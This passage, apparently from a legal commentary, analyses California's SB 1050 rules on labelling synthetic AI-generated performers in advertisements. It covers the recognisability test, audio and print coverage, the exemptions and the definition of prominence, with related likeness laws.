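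The same doubt applies to the web banner. The woman's face is as realistic there as in the video, but she only looks out of the picture. The definition lists "visual" performances separately from "audiovisual" ones, so a performance does not need sound. "Visual" could cover a still portrait, but it could also refer only to silent video.

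## Why the performer must not be an identifiable person

A lifelike figure made with generative AI is not a synthetic performer if people can recognize it as a real person. The definition covers only an apparent performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company.

In the skin-cream video, the generated woman fits these words because she doesn't resemble anyone viewers could name. The narrator does not fit them, because many listeners will recognize the actor's voice. So the woman may need a label, but the narrator does not, even though the actor never spoke any of the script.

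The exclusion of identifiable people is hard to reconcile with some of the arguments for the bill. At a June hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Shane Gusman of SAG-AFTRA said that consumers may assume the person in an ad is real and has benefited from the product. A listener who hears a famous actor's cloned voice praise a product could easily assume the same. A week later, Tim Friedlander, the voice actors' representative, complained in testimony also transcribed by CalMatters that advertisers clone real voices "almost always without consumer awareness", but the bill he was supporting doesn't require ads to label clones of well-known voices.

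The definition probably excludes identifiable people because likeness law already covered them. But that law protects the person copied, and once an actor has agreed to be cloned, it gives the audience no right to know that the performance never took place. SB 1146, the failed companion bill on health advertising, would have required a notice when either replicas of real people or synthetic performers appeared as health care providers.

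### From how a figure was made to whether anyone recognizes it

The February draft had a different test, based on the figure's origin and its makers' intent. As the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it, a synthetic performer was one "not based on, derived from, or intended to depict" any particular identifiable person "as described in Civil Code section 3344", the main likeness statute.

That test would have been awkward to apply. An ad showing a face modeled on an unknown actor would have needed no label, because the face was "based on" a particular person, even if no viewer recognized the actor. Advertisers could also have argued that any generated face is "derived from" the real faces in the training data. The word "particular" was a reasonable answer to that argument, but settling it would have required examining how the figure was made.

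In April Senator Ashby agreed to replace the clause with a test of whether the performer is recognizable. The committee's amendment excluded anyone recognizable as an "identifiable natural human performer", and the version described by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses in May omitted "human". New York's law already used similar wording. The opponents seem not to have objected to the wording, since TechNet's (2026) proposed redraft in June kept "identifiable natural performer".

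The last change replaced "performer" with "person". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still used "performer" in its June analysis of SB 1050, but its summary of the companion bill, SB 1146, already used "person", so the drafters probably copied the word from that bill. They made the change by 19 August, the date of the final amendments in LegiScan's history.

The change from "performer" to "person" matters if the cosmetics company clones a well-known dermatologist who has never acted. Under the spring wording, someone could argue that the ad needed a label because viewers recognized a doctor and not a "performer". The final wording excludes the clone because viewers can recognize it as a particular person.

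The table covers only the identity test. "Yes" means the figure could be a synthetic performer if it also meets the other tests.

| Figure | February draft | April wording | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed clone of a famous actor | No | No | No |
| Clone of a famous dermatologist | No | Arguably | No |
| Avatar copied from an unknown actor | No | Probably | Probably |
| Accidental double of a famous actress | Yes | No | No |
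| Famous virtual influencer with no human original | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Senate staff described the April amendments as narrowing the definition. For avatars of unknown actors they seem to have widened it.

The recognition test is also easier to investigate. A prosecutor can start by showing people the ad and asking who the figure is. The prosecutor would have needed the advertiser's production files to show that the figure was not "based on" anyone.

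### The law on the other side of the line

Section 3344 of the Civil Code provides the main remedy for people whose identity an advertiser uses without consent. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), the injured person is entitled to actual damages or $750, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. A court may add punitive damages, and the losing side pays the winner's legal fees.

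Under the statute's identity test for photographs and video, a person is "readily identifiable" if someone looking with the naked eye "can reasonably determine" that the person shown is the plaintiff. The plaintiff need not be famous, because a judge or juror can compare the picture with the plaintiff in the courtroom.

People shown only as members of a group, such as the audience at a play or a crowd in the street, cannot sue under the photograph provisions unless the picture singles them out as individuals. If the company had filmed a real crowd for its video, most of the people in it would probably have had no claim.

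Ashby also carried **SB 1111**, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 as Chapter 862. It provides that "a voice or likeness includes a digital replica" for the purposes of section 3344. A replica must be highly realistic, computer-generated and "readily identifiable" as a particular individual. That individual must either not have performed at all or have given a performance whose fundamental character has since been altered. Like SB 1050, the bill takes effect on 1 January 2027.

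SB 1111 had two failed predecessors. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1111* (2026) records that SB 970 stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2024 and that the Governor vetoed SB 11 in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026), the Governor vetoed SB 11 over a consumer warning requirement that SB 1111 left out.

SB 1111 also removes a protection that employers have had since 1971. If an employee's picture was only incidental to an ad, the law presumed that the employer had not knowingly used it without consent. Committee staff called this rule outdated because photographs are now so easy to edit. A company that puts a clone of its own laboratory technician in a commercial can no longer rely on the presumption.

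**AB 2602.** This 2024 law governs the contract between a performer and whoever wants the replica. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) quotes the kind of clause it was aimed at, which covered a person's actual or simulated voice and likeness "throughout the universe and in perpetuity". Under the committee's amendments, a term is unenforceable only if three things are true:

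- It allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses".
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the license nor a union contract that covers replicas.

The enacted section of the Labor Code kept the requirement that all three conditions be met, though some later summaries treat the second and third as alternatives. As a result, an unknown actor without a lawyer has more protection against a vague clause than a famous actor with one, who can sign a fairly broad license.

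AB 1836, the 2024 law on replicas of dead celebrities, amended section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, from which SB 1111 takes its definition of a digital replica. Another part of that section already gave heirs control over the use of a celebrity's likeness in advertising for 70 years after the celebrity's death.

An ad with a replica of a dead person such as James Dean most likely needs no label under SB 1050, because viewers can still recognize him as an identifiable person. Senate staff wrote that existing law did not cover a generated human who matches no "living, breathing human being", which might suggest that a replica of Dean should count as synthetic, but the enacted text does not limit identifiable people to the living. The ad also no longer needs permission from Dean's heirs under section 3344.1, because he died in September 1955 and the section's 70-year term has ended.

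### Imitated voices and *Midler v. Ford*

In the mid-1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing her version of "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, a former backup singer for Midler, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible.

Midler sued, and in 1988 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that she had no claim under section 3344, because the voice in the ad was Hedwig's own and "likeness" meant a visual image. But the court allowed a claim under California's common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Under that law, sellers commit a wrong if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

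SB 1111 expands "voice" in section 3344 to include a digital replica, so a singer whose voice an advertiser clones with AI can now sue under the statute without being widely known. The rule in *Midler* still governs human impressionists because their imitations are not computer-generated.

Suppose the cosmetics company asks a voice generator for a husky blues singer and gets a voice that listeners take for one particular star. SB 1050 requires no label because the voice is recognizable as hers, even though the company cloned no recording. If the company intended the resemblance, she may well have a claim under *Midler*, and perhaps under section 3344 too. A husky voice that is merely typical of the genre can be a synthetic performer because it doesn't identify anyone.

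An advertiser can therefore avoid the label by making its performer resemble a particular real person, but that usually means paying the person or risking a lawsuit. This would cost far more than avoiding the label is worth if the person is a celebrity, but it might be quite cheap if the person is unknown.

### Who has to recognize the performer

Section 17610, as GovBuddy reproduces it, does not specify who must be able to recognize the performer. Almost everyone is recognizable to their family and friends. If their recognition is enough, the law does not cover clones of real people.

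There is a respectable argument that even an unknown actor is an "identifiable person". The text refers to "any" identifiable person, and the legislature replaced "performer" with the broader "person". Unknown people can sue under section 3344, which the February draft cited. Assembly staff also described synthetic performers as figures that "do not correspond to any particular human being", and a clone of an unknown actor does correspond to one. Since a violation is a crime, a court might resolve any doubt in the advertiser's favor.

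The alternative is to ask whether the people who see or hear the ad would recognize the performer. This fits the rest of the definition, which concerns the impression a performance creates, and the act's findings, which concern what consumers have an interest in knowing. An actor's cousin would recognize him in the skin-cream video, but that doesn't inform a stranger who watches it.

The friends-and-family reading would also leave a large loophole. An advertiser could pay someone a modest fee for a face scan, generate every future performance from it and never label an ad. That person would have consented, so section 3344 would not stop this either.

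I think a court should judge recognizability by the ad's actual audience, with some flexibility, and the word "recognizable" leaves room for that. A car dealer whose clone appears in local commercials may be unknown in most of California but familiar to half the town where the ads run. An older film star remains recognizable even if teenagers don't know who she is. The statute sets no percentage, but recognition by a substantial minority of the audience ought to be enough.

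California's other attempts at an identity test describe how good the copy must be, but not how many people must know the original. The 2024 committee amendments to AB 2602 would have covered a simulation that "a layperson" could not readily distinguish from the real voice or likeness. SB 970 would have covered a synthetic voice or likeness that a "reasonable person" would believe to be genuine.

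*Midler* gives examples of evidence that people recognized a performer. Midler reported that a number of people had told her the commercial sounded exactly like her record. Hedwig's friends thought Midler was singing, and so did a manager in the entertainment business who did not work for Midler. But they all recognized a star, so the case does not establish what should happen when only a performer's friends can recognize the performer.

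Whoever sues under SB 1050 will normally also have to prove that the figure is not recognizable as a real person. The obvious way is to show the ad to a sample of its audience and ask, without hints, who the performer is. It is good evidence for the plaintiff if hardly anyone names a real person. The advertiser might respond by calling the actor behind the avatar and several of the actor's friends as witnesses. Their testimony would defeat the claim if recognition by friends and family is enough to make a performer identifiable, but it would prove very little if the test is whether the ad's audience would recognize the performer.

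### Stock avatars and digital twins

This uncertainty is likely to matter most for stock avatars, which are ready-made presenters in an advertising or video tool. The customer chooses one and types a script, and the software generates a video of the presenter speaking it.

Many stock avatars are copies of real people. When TikTok added avatars to its Symphony advertising tools in June 2024, it said the stock ones were made with paid actors and licensed for commercial use. Synthesia, a London company known mainly for corporate videos, also builds stock avatars from footage of actors. The actors have agreed to this use, but most viewers have never heard of them.

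A stock avatar of this kind can be both a digital replica under the Civil Code and a synthetic performer under SB 1050. Anyone who compared it with the actor could identify the actor, which is what matters under section 3344. But the audience does not recognize the actor, who never gave the performance. Neither statute makes the two categories mutually exclusive, and the remedies in section 3344 are in addition to any others. The advertiser may therefore need both the actor's consent and a label.

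An avatar that appears in hundreds of ads may become familiar. Viewers who think "that's the woman from all those commercials" have recognized the avatar but still could not identify a human being, so its popularity should not exempt it. That could change if the actor behind the avatar became famous.

The tool company's license can show that the actor consented, but not that viewers know who the actor is, so it does not settle the question. Until a court does, advertisers would be sensible to label any ad that uses a stock avatar and meets the law's other conditions.

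Whether a fashion model's digital twin needs a label probably depends on whether shoppers would recognize the model. In March 2025, the clothing company H&M announced plans for digital twins of 30 models, who would keep the rights to their twins and be paid for their use. If a supermodel's twin applies skin cream in a video ad, shoppers will know who she is, so no label is necessary. Photographers and casting agents might recognize a working catalog model, but shoppers probably would not, so her twin probably needs a label.

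Showing the catalog model's name on screen would strengthen the case for leaving out the label, since viewers could then find out who she is. Whether that makes her "recognizable" is debatable, because viewers would be relying on the caption, not her face. An invented name, such as "Sarah, 34, Fresno" under a generated face, should make no difference because it does not identify anyone.

### Composites, lookalikes and famous inventions

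If a designer combined the eyes of one actor, the jaw of another and the smile of a third, the February draft might have excluded the resulting face because it was "derived from" particular people. Under the final text, the face is a synthetic performer unless one of the three actors is still recognizable. The definition also lists a "figure" and a "voice" separately, so a generated figure that viewers don't recognize can still be a synthetic performer even if it speaks with a star's cloned voice.

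With billions of people alive, most generated faces probably resemble somebody by chance. If any resemblance were enough to make a performer identifiable, an advertiser could search for a double after a prosecutor complained and claim that the ad had never needed a label. The words "recognizable as" should prevent this, because they require viewers to take the figure for a particular person, not just notice that it looks a bit like someone.

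A dispute of this kind has already arisen over Tilly Norwood. In October 2025 the Scottish actress Briony Monroe said she believed the character was based on her. Norwood's makers denied it and said they had created the character from scratch. Under the February draft, whether an ad with Norwood needed a label would have depended on who was right, while under the enacted test it depends on whether viewers recognize Monroe when they see Norwood.

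Sometimes a figure unintentionally looks so much like a famous actress that most viewers mistake it for her. SB 1050 then requires no label, because its definition of a synthetic performer excludes identifiable people even when the resemblance is accidental. Section 3344 may not apply at first either, since it covers only a person who "knowingly" uses someone's likeness. But if the actress writes to the advertiser and it keeps running the ad, it will find it much harder to claim that it did not know.

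Millions of people can recognize the virtual influencer Lil' Miquela, who has a name, a biography and a career, but she is not a natural person. An ad that shows her can therefore need a label if she meets the technology and realism tests. Without the word "natural," her owners could argue that she was an identifiable person. If her animators recorded an actor's movements to make her walk, that would not exempt the ad unless viewers could recognize the actor.

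### The actor's voice and the generated woman

The law does not cover the cloned narration in the skin-cream video as long as enough listeners recognize the actor's voice. A listener can identify the actor without immediately recalling the name, for example by thinking "that's the captain from the submarine film", but finding the voice vaguely familiar is not enough.

The result could change if the company's sound engineers lowered the clone's pitch and removed the actor's accent. If nobody recognized him anymore, the voice would become a synthetic performer, even though it came from the same recordings under the same license. A fully licensed clone of an ordinary professional narrator would probably need a label too, unlike the star's unaltered clone, because most people who narrate commercials are unknown to their listeners.

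The woman is a simpler case because nobody modeled her on a real person and viewers do not mistake her for one. The company cannot rely on the actor's fame in her case, because the identity test applies separately to each figure or voice.

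## Which advertisements are covered

A company has to label a synthetic performer only if the performer is in an "advertisement". Section 17610(a)(1), as GovBuddy reproduces it, defines an advertisement as any "audio, video, or audiovisual message, statement, audiovisual recording, digital communication ..." that is meant to sell goods or services or can reasonably be expected to. The skin-cream video and the radio spot plainly qualify, but the web banner probably does not because it is a still picture.

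The definition covers messages "disseminated in any manner or by any means", so a cinema commercial, a screen beside a supermarket checkout, a clip on the company's own website and a live stream can all count. The main limit is that the operative sentence requires publication in an advertising medium. A telephone sales call that uses a generated voice is an audio message with a sales purpose, but it is doubtful that anyone has "published" it in a medium.

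### Radio and podcast ads

Audio ads were in the bill in February, out in April and back in June.

| Version | Form of the ad | Audio-only ads | Still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| February draft | No limit | Covered | Covered |
| 23 April amendments | "video or audiovisual" | Expressly excluded | Probably not covered |
| 11 June amendments and chaptered text | "audio, video, or audiovisual" | Covered | Probably not covered |

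The April exclusion was one of several changes that Senator Ashby accepted to meet what the Senate Judiciary Committee called "stakeholder concerns". It matched an exemption in New York's law, but the bill still listed a "voice" as a possible synthetic performer. On 8 June, TechNet pointed out that this left it unclear whether a video showing only real people needed a label if it had a generated narrator, and proposed deleting "voice".

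Three days later the legislature resolved the inconsistency in the opposite way, by keeping "voice", dropping the exclusion, and adding "audio" to the definitions of an advertisement, an advertising medium and a synthetic performer. An advertisement with a generated narrator can now require a label whether or not it has pictures.

Peter Kellison of the California Broadcasters Association told the Assembly privacy committee on 16 June that his members were "unclear about the purpose served". A week later, according to a CalMatters transcript, he told the arts committee that local radio sells ads in slots of 15 to 30 seconds and has no screen, so a station can't show the notice while the sales message continues. Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association also warned of "operational challenges" for very short ads. Before the final votes, groups representing businesses that create, place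 and distribute advertising asked legislators to restore the exemption. They argued in a floor alert that a spoken notice "consumes scarce airtime" and that the worry about synthetic performers is weakest in audio.

The airtime cost is real but small. At an unhurried 150 words a minute, "no human performer is depicted" takes two seconds. That is about a seventh of a 15-second spot and a fifteenth of a 30-second one. Assemblymember Tina McKinnor told the arts committee that her own campaign ads already fit in a rapid statement of who paid for them, and that saying "AI generated" takes one second. (Those two words may not be close enough to the statute's model labels.)

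The floor alert's other point, that audio matters least, is harder to accept. Tim Friedlander, the voice actors' representative, argued for including audio partly because the market is large, citing a projection that podcasting will be worth $17 billion by 2030. He said more than 90% of California's podcast audience listens on smartphones while on the move. He also argued that a human performer brings accountability to an ad. The market figures show that many people hear these ads, but not that the ads mislead them. Still, someone listening in a car has only the voice to judge by, and can't look for visual flaws such as strange fingers or read a caption.

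The organizations' view has some merit when the voice is just an announcer. A generated face with perfect skin seems to be evidence that a skin cream works, but few listeners suppose that a radio announcer has used the product. This difference disappears if the radio voice plays a satisfied customer.

Chris Ward, who chairs the arts committee, listed audio-only commercials among the subjects that still needed technical work. Legislators amended the bill twice more in August, but the chaptered text has the same audio wording as the Assembly privacy committee's June summary.

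### Still images and print

The web banner is the hardest part of the campaign to classify. On a narrow reading, the words "audio, video, or audiovisual" apply to everything that follows them, so a "digital communication" or "other representation" must have sound or moving pictures. On a broad reading, they apply only to the first item or two, so the later items include any banner, magazine page or billboard.

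The grammar gives the broad reading some support, because one item in the list, "audiovisual recording", has its own adjective and would not need another. But this is probably just untidy drafting. "Audiovisual recording" was already in the February list, and the April amendment inserted a new adjective after "any" without changing the rest.

The April text offers a better argument for the broad reading. It limited ads to "video or audiovisual" ones and also expressly excluded audio-only ads. If the adjectives had applied to the whole list, they would already have excluded radio, and the express exclusion would have been unnecessary. However, drafters often add such exclusions to remove doubt.

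The case for the narrow reading is stronger. On the broad reading, the adjectives add almost nothing, because every video, radio spot and poster is a "representation" anyway, and courts try not to treat words as pointless. The broad reading also makes the June amendments hard to explain. Deleting the exclusion would have been enough to bring radio back, but the legislature also added "audio" to the start of the definition, without restoring still images there. This suggests that the drafters thought the opening words decided which forms the law covers.

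Two other definitions bear on the question:

- **The performer.** A synthetic performer can give an "audio, audiovisual, or visual performance". The word "visual" is the best textual argument for covering still pictures. But the definition of an advertisement separates "video" from "audiovisual" in the same way, so a "visual performance" is most naturally one in a silent video. The performer definition also describes who counts as a performer, not which ads the law covers.
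- **The medium.** An advertising medium carries "an audio or audiovisual advertisement". If the legislature had wanted to regulate posters and magazine pages, it would be odd to define the media that carry them without mentioning either. The list of media does include a "publisher", but publishers run podcasts and websites with video.

A news site that carries video commercials is an advertising medium, so the medium definition alone would not exempt a banner on the same site. For a company that owns only paper billboards, though, the definition is a second reason to think the law does not apply.

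The law most likely does not cover still images or print, which would mean the skin-cream company does not have to label the banner. The misdemeanor penalty is another reason to read the law narrowly. But no court has decided the point, so a cautious company might reasonably use the same label on every ad in the campaign.

The exclusion also doesn't apply to moving images. If the woman on the banner blinks and lifts the jar, the banner is a short silent video. A slideshow of her photographs set to music is an audiovisual message, and so is a television commercial that shows her photograph for three seconds, although it may be debatable whether she is performing in either.

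The sponsor's acne ad, with before-and-after images of a synthetic teenager, would need a label in a video, but the same two images in a magazine probably would not. Subdivision (d)(3) preserves the ordinary law against misleading advertising, so that law would still apply to the magazine ad, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the pictures were misleading.

### Whether the message is selling something

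An ad must be "intended to induce", or "reasonably expected to induce", a purchase of goods or services "as described in Section 17500". Because either intention or a reasonable expectation is enough, a company can't avoid coverage by calling its commercial a short film or educational content. A two-minute video in which a generated woman talks about her grandmother and never mentions the price of a skin cream is still an ad if it would reasonably be expected to induce people to buy the cream.

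The reference to section 17500 may bring in houses and other products that are not "goods" in the usual sense of movable things, because that section also covers statements made to sell real estate. A video in which a generated agent walks viewers through an apartment is therefore probably an advertisement. It probably would be even without the reference, because the agency is also selling its services.

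A brand that pays for a video by a virtual influencer clearly intends to sell something. For unpaid videos, the circumstances matter. It is reasonable to expect a purchase if the influencer names a dress and links to the shop, but not if she only dances in a dress she doesn't identify.

The New York Times article that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted describes a photograph of Lil' Miquela with Nancy Pelosi at a San Francisco music festival. It also mentions Mia Zelu, an AI influencer with 167,000 followers, who "attended" Wimbledon. Posts like these build an audience that brands will later pay to reach, but that alone probably doesn't make each post an ad. The Pelosi picture would also fail the form test because it is a photograph, and so would a sponsored photograph, even one that earned its makers tens of thousands of dollars. Since influencers do a lot of their work in photographs,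 the law won't cover some of the paid promotion that Senate staff used to explain why it was needed.

**AI shopping hosts.** A live stream in which an AI-generated host presents products and tells viewers to order now is an advertisement, however long it is. The case of a talking avatar on a shop's website is less clear. The avatar is in an audiovisual "digital communication", but it is selling when it recommends a cream and not when it explains how to return one. A company whose avatar does both would find it easier to label the avatar throughout. A text-only chatbot has no voice or figure to label.

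**Political ads.** SB 1050 applies to ads that encourage a purchase, not a vote, so it doesn't require a label on a campaign commercial that uses a generated "neighbor". McKinnor's own campaign ads, which she used as a comparison, are therefore a kind of advertising the bill doesn't cover. Another California law, AB 2355 of 2024, requires political committees to disclose when AI has generated or substantially altered their ads. SB 1050 could still apply if a campaign used a synthetic performer to sell merchandise such as hats.

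**Charity appeals.** A donation is not normally a purchase either. A charity could show a generated child asking for help with hospital bills and have no duty under SB 1050, though many donors would feel more deceived by this than by an invented skin-cream customer. General rules against fraud would still apply. A commercial for tickets to the charity's gala is an ad, because the buyer gets dinner and a show. Gift catalogs are harder to classify, because the donor nominally buys a goat for a distant family but actually gives money to the charity's general work.

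Job ads are probably not covered, because they try to persuade people to sell their labor, not to buy anything. The employer does buy services, but reading the ad as inducing that purchase is strained, since the employer made the ad. The result changes if the generated recruiter is promoting a paid training course, or if a staffing agency is using the ad to win employers as customers.

Ads for free products are harder to classify. An app that never charges its users involves no purchase in the ordinary sense, but many "free" apps make money from subscriptions and extras, and an ad for one of these can reasonably be expected to lead to sales.

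The purchase test makes some of these results look arbitrary, but it also helps limit the law to commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political or charitable appeals. The legislature described the label as a "purely factual commercial disclosure" for this reason.

### Ads for films, games and other expressive works

Subdivision (d)(4) exempts ads for expressive works such as films, television programs, documentaries and video games if the synthetic performer's use in the ad is "consistent with its use in the expressive work". The bill included a version of this exemption from the start.

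If a film stars a generated actress, its trailer can show her without a label. This is presumably because viewers will see the same performer in the film, so the trailer represents it accurately.

Suppose the film has only human actors, and the studio's ad shows a generated "audience member" praising it. The exemption does not apply, because she isn't in the film and so her use in the ad can't be consistent with her use in the film. Nor does it apply to a generated voice that narrates the trailer but not the film, which studios could overlook if they regard trailer narration as routine production work.

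The exemption also depends on what the ad is selling. If the generated actress appears in character to promote the skin cream, the ad is for a cosmetic, not an expressive work. A joint commercial for the film and the cream is a harder case, and relying on the exemption would be risky because half of the ad sells something the exemption doesn't cover.

A synthetic character's use in a trailer can be "consistent" with its use in the film without being identical. Trailers often contain lines and shots that editors later cut from the film, and a character who says something slightly different in the trailer is still playing the same role. It is less clear whether the use is consistent when a synthetic villain steps out of the story to tell viewers about a ticket discount, because the villain does not sell tickets in the film.

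The list of exempt works ended with "other similar audiovisual works" in April and "other similar audio or audiovisual works" by June, which fits the decision to cover audio ads. A commercial for an album can therefore use the album's generated singer without a label, and an ad for an audiobook can use its generated narrator. A printed novel is not an audio or audiovisual work, so a video ad in which a generated woman reads from one probably needs a label. The publisher could argue that the words "including, but not limited to" extend the exemption to novels, but the listed examples all have sound or moving pictures.

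### Translation and accessibility

The April amendments added an exemption for ads that use AI "solely" to translate a human performer. TechNet asked for the exemption to also cover "other accessibility features", such as audio descriptions, sign-language overlays and better captions. Its representative, Robert Boykin, repeated the request at both June hearings. The final text of subdivision (d)(5) includes TechNet's phrase. LegiScan records no amendments between 11 June and 13 August, so the legislature must have added the phrase in August.

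The new words matter more for some of TechNet's examples than for others. Captions are text, so they would not have counted as synthetic performers anyway. An audio description, which tells blind viewers what is happening on screen, needs a voice, and a generated voice could easily sound like a human narrator. A generated sign-language interpreter is a realistic human figure. Without the exemption, a company that used either to make an ad accessible might have had to label the ad.

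A skin-cream commercial with a filmed, little-known actress shows how the exemption works. The company uses AI to dub her English lines into Spanish and adjust her lips to match. It needs no label, because AI has only translated a human performance. It could also add a generated interpreter who signs the same lines in a corner of the screen. (If the actress were famous and the Spanish voice were recognizably hers, the voice would not be a synthetic performer in the first place.)

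The exemption doesn't cover the company's actual video. Dubbing the generated woman into Spanish wouldn't make it exempt, because there is no human performer to translate. Adding an audio description for blind viewers wouldn't either, because the company also used generative AI to create the woman. Both the original and the accessible version need a label.

The word "solely" could exclude ads that use generative AI for both translation and something else. Suppose the filmed actress speaks dubbed Spanish in front of a generated kitchen. On a literal reading, the kitchen would cost the ad its translation exemption, and the dubbed voice might then need a label. A more sensible reading would consider only the AI that made the voice or figure in question, since a kitchen is not a performer. The statute's phrase "the use of the generative artificial intelligence" allows this reading but doesn't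 require it.

The statute does not define "accessibility features". TechNet's examples all help people with disabilities, and the exemption should probably stay close to that purpose. A company that replaces a written product description with a generated presenter could claim that video is more accessible than text, but almost any company that makes a commercial could claim the same. A generated interpreter who stops signing the script to demonstrate the product, such as by applying a cream, is also more than an accessibility feature.

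### AI-made doctors

The June version of SB 1050 contained another exception, which some summaries may still include. It concerned SB 1146, a companion bill by Senator Lena Gonzalez on ads in which AI-made doctors and other health care providers promote health products. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1146.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1146 (Gonzalez)* (2026) quotes Gonzalez's statement that one investigation found more than 100 such videos in a single month. It also describes a fake video in which Robert Lustig, an endocrinologist at the University of California, San Francisco, appeared to promote "liquid pearls" for weight loss.

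SB 1146 would have required ads with a synthetic health care provider to disclose that AI had generated or substantially altered the provider, or that no human provider was shown. It covered personal, family or household products that sellers market as having a health benefit. To avoid overlapping duties, the June version of SB 1050 would have exempted the makers of ads with a synthetic health care provider if both bills became law.

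SB 1146 passed the Senate 36–0 and two Assembly committees with one vote against it, then stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August. The latest version on GovBuddy's *SB 1146* (2026) is from 11 June. The chaptered text of SB 1050 has no exception for health ads. Even if the June wording had remained, it would have had no effect, because it applied only if both bills passed.

A generated doctor is therefore subject to the same rules as any other synthetic performer. If the skin-cream company puts its woman in a white coat and has her recommend the cream for eczema, the video needs the ordinary label. That label is less useful than the one in SB 1146 because viewers learn from it that the performer is synthetic, but not that no health care provider is recommending the treatment. The fake Lustig video would need no label under SB 1050 because viewers can recognize him as a real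 person. He would have to rely on likeness law, and patients would have to rely on the general rules against misleading ads.

A separate 2025 law, AB 489 by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, took effect on 1 January 2026. California already restricted the use of titles such as "M.D." by people without a license. AB 489 extends these restrictions to companies that develop or deploy AI systems whose advertising or functions use such terms to imply a license that doesn't exist. It also forbids AI systems to imply that their care or advice comes from a licensed human. The health licensing boards can enforce it.

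AB 489 most clearly applies to a chatbot that introduces itself as a nurse. It is less certain that a cosmetics company "deploys" an AI system by using a video generator to make one commercial, and a white coat without a title may not count as a prohibited term. But if the law does apply to a generated "Dr. Chen, M.D.", an SB 1050 label will not make the title lawful.

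## When a performer appears prominently

An advertisement needs a label only if it "prominently includes" a synthetic performer. In everyday English, a prominent performer is one who stands out. The definition in section 17610(a)(5), as GovBuddy reproduces it, depends instead on what the performer does, and any one of three uses is enough:

- **Demonstration.** The performer is "in the foreground and demonstrating or illustrating the product or service".
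- **Narration.** The performer provides or voices the narration or the commercial message, on or off camera.
- **Reaction.** The performer is "illustrating or reacting to" that narration or message.

A generated chef who slices a tomato with the advertised knife meets the demonstration test, and a generated voice that lists the knife's features meets the narration test. A generated dinner guest meets the reaction test by looking impressed when the voice says the knife will stay sharp for ten years, even if the guest never speaks or touches the knife.

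Some summaries leave out the reaction test. Jablon and Malouf, writing two days after the bill passed, describe only the other two tests. An advertiser relying on their account would wrongly conclude that the dinner guest needs no label.

### How the limit entered the bill

The bill originally had no such limit. In February it covered anyone who chose "to use or cause to be used a synthetic performer" in connection with an ad, according to the Senate privacy committee's analysis. The Senate floor analysis of the April text describes no limit either.

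It is less clear what the 11 June amendments changed. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of them describes the duty without the word "prominently", and none of the five definitions it lists is for that word. Taken alone, the analysis suggests that the June bill still covered every synthetic performer in an ad.

The bill's opponents contradicted each other at the 16 June hearing about whether it limited disclosure to ads where synthetic performers appear prominently. In CalMatters' transcript, Robert Boykin of TechNet objected to "the recent removal of the word prominently", while Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association asked for clarification of a "new amendment limiting disclosure where synthetic performers appear prominently". Both repeated their statements a week later before the arts committee.

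Patack was probably right. TechNet itself had complained in its letter of 8 June that the bill required a label "whenever an advertisement includes a synthetic performer", so the April text had no prominence limit to remove. At the arts committee's hearing, also transcribed by CalMatters, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur said that prominence "should be a little more defined", and the chair, Chris Ward, wanted a more specific definition too. Their requests make most sense if the word was already in the bill. By 30 June, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026), Boykin no longer mentioned a removal, while Patack was still asking for more detail.

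The privacy committee's analysis may describe an earlier draft of the June amendments. It also lacks the phrase "realistic impression", which the committee's chair used at the hearing. The word "prominently" most likely entered the bill on 11 June without a definition, but only the June text could settle this.

Legislators must have added the definition on 13 or 19 August, the only later amendment dates in LegiScan's history. TechNet's August floor alert already quotes from the reaction test, but it doesn't show which date is right or whether all three tests were added together.

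Ward had expected the Judiciary Committee to work on the definition, but it passed the bill without amendment. CalMatters lists no further hearing until the floor sessions of 31 August, when the two houses spent about three minutes in total on the bill. A court will therefore find very little evidence of why the legislature chose these three tests.

### Prominent performers in the background

The reaction test departs furthest from ordinary English because, unlike the demonstration test, it does not require the performer to be in the foreground. When a legislature includes a condition in one item of a list but omits it from another, courts usually assume the difference is intentional.

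Suppose a human actor in a pasta sauce commercial says the sauce tastes like his grandmother's. At the far end of the table, a synthetic performer playing his uncle raises his eyebrows and nods. The ad needs a label because the uncle is reacting to the commercial message, even though few viewers would call him prominent.

The reaction test also means that the foreground condition matters in fewer cases. If a generated man at the back of a café watches videos on a phone while the narrator praises its battery life, he fails the demonstration test because he is in the background, but he is still prominent because he illustrates the narration. The foreground condition still matters if the narrator is talking about the phone's price, because the man then shows the product without illustrating the narration.

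The scope of the reaction test depends mainly on the phrase "commercial message", which the statute does not define. The phrase could mean everything the ad communicates. Almost every figure in an ad would then illustrate the message, because advertisers rarely pay for people who contribute nothing to it, and "prominently" would exclude hardly anyone.

The message is better read as a particular claim, offer or slogan, whether spoken or shown on screen. To be prominent under the reaction test, a figure must respond to that claim or show what it describes. The criminal penalty is another reason to prefer this narrower reading.

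### TechNet's proposed exemption

In its letter of 8 June, which the Assembly privacy committee quotes, TechNet asked to exempt performers "used for illustrative or thematic purposes". The exemption would have applied only if the performer did not endorse the product or make a material representation about it. The letter's examples were blurry generated figures that give an ad "lifestyle context" and a generated hand that models a product.

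The August definition did nearly the opposite by making "illustrating" the product or the message a reason to require a label. In its floor alert, TechNet called the definition "overbroad" and said that it "provides no meaningful clarity" and contradicted the ordinary understanding of "prominently". The coalition predicted that putting warning labels on ordinary creative content would make the labels less effective where they mattered. It asked legislators to exclude illustrative and thematic uses that make no material representation, but the final text contains no such exclusion.

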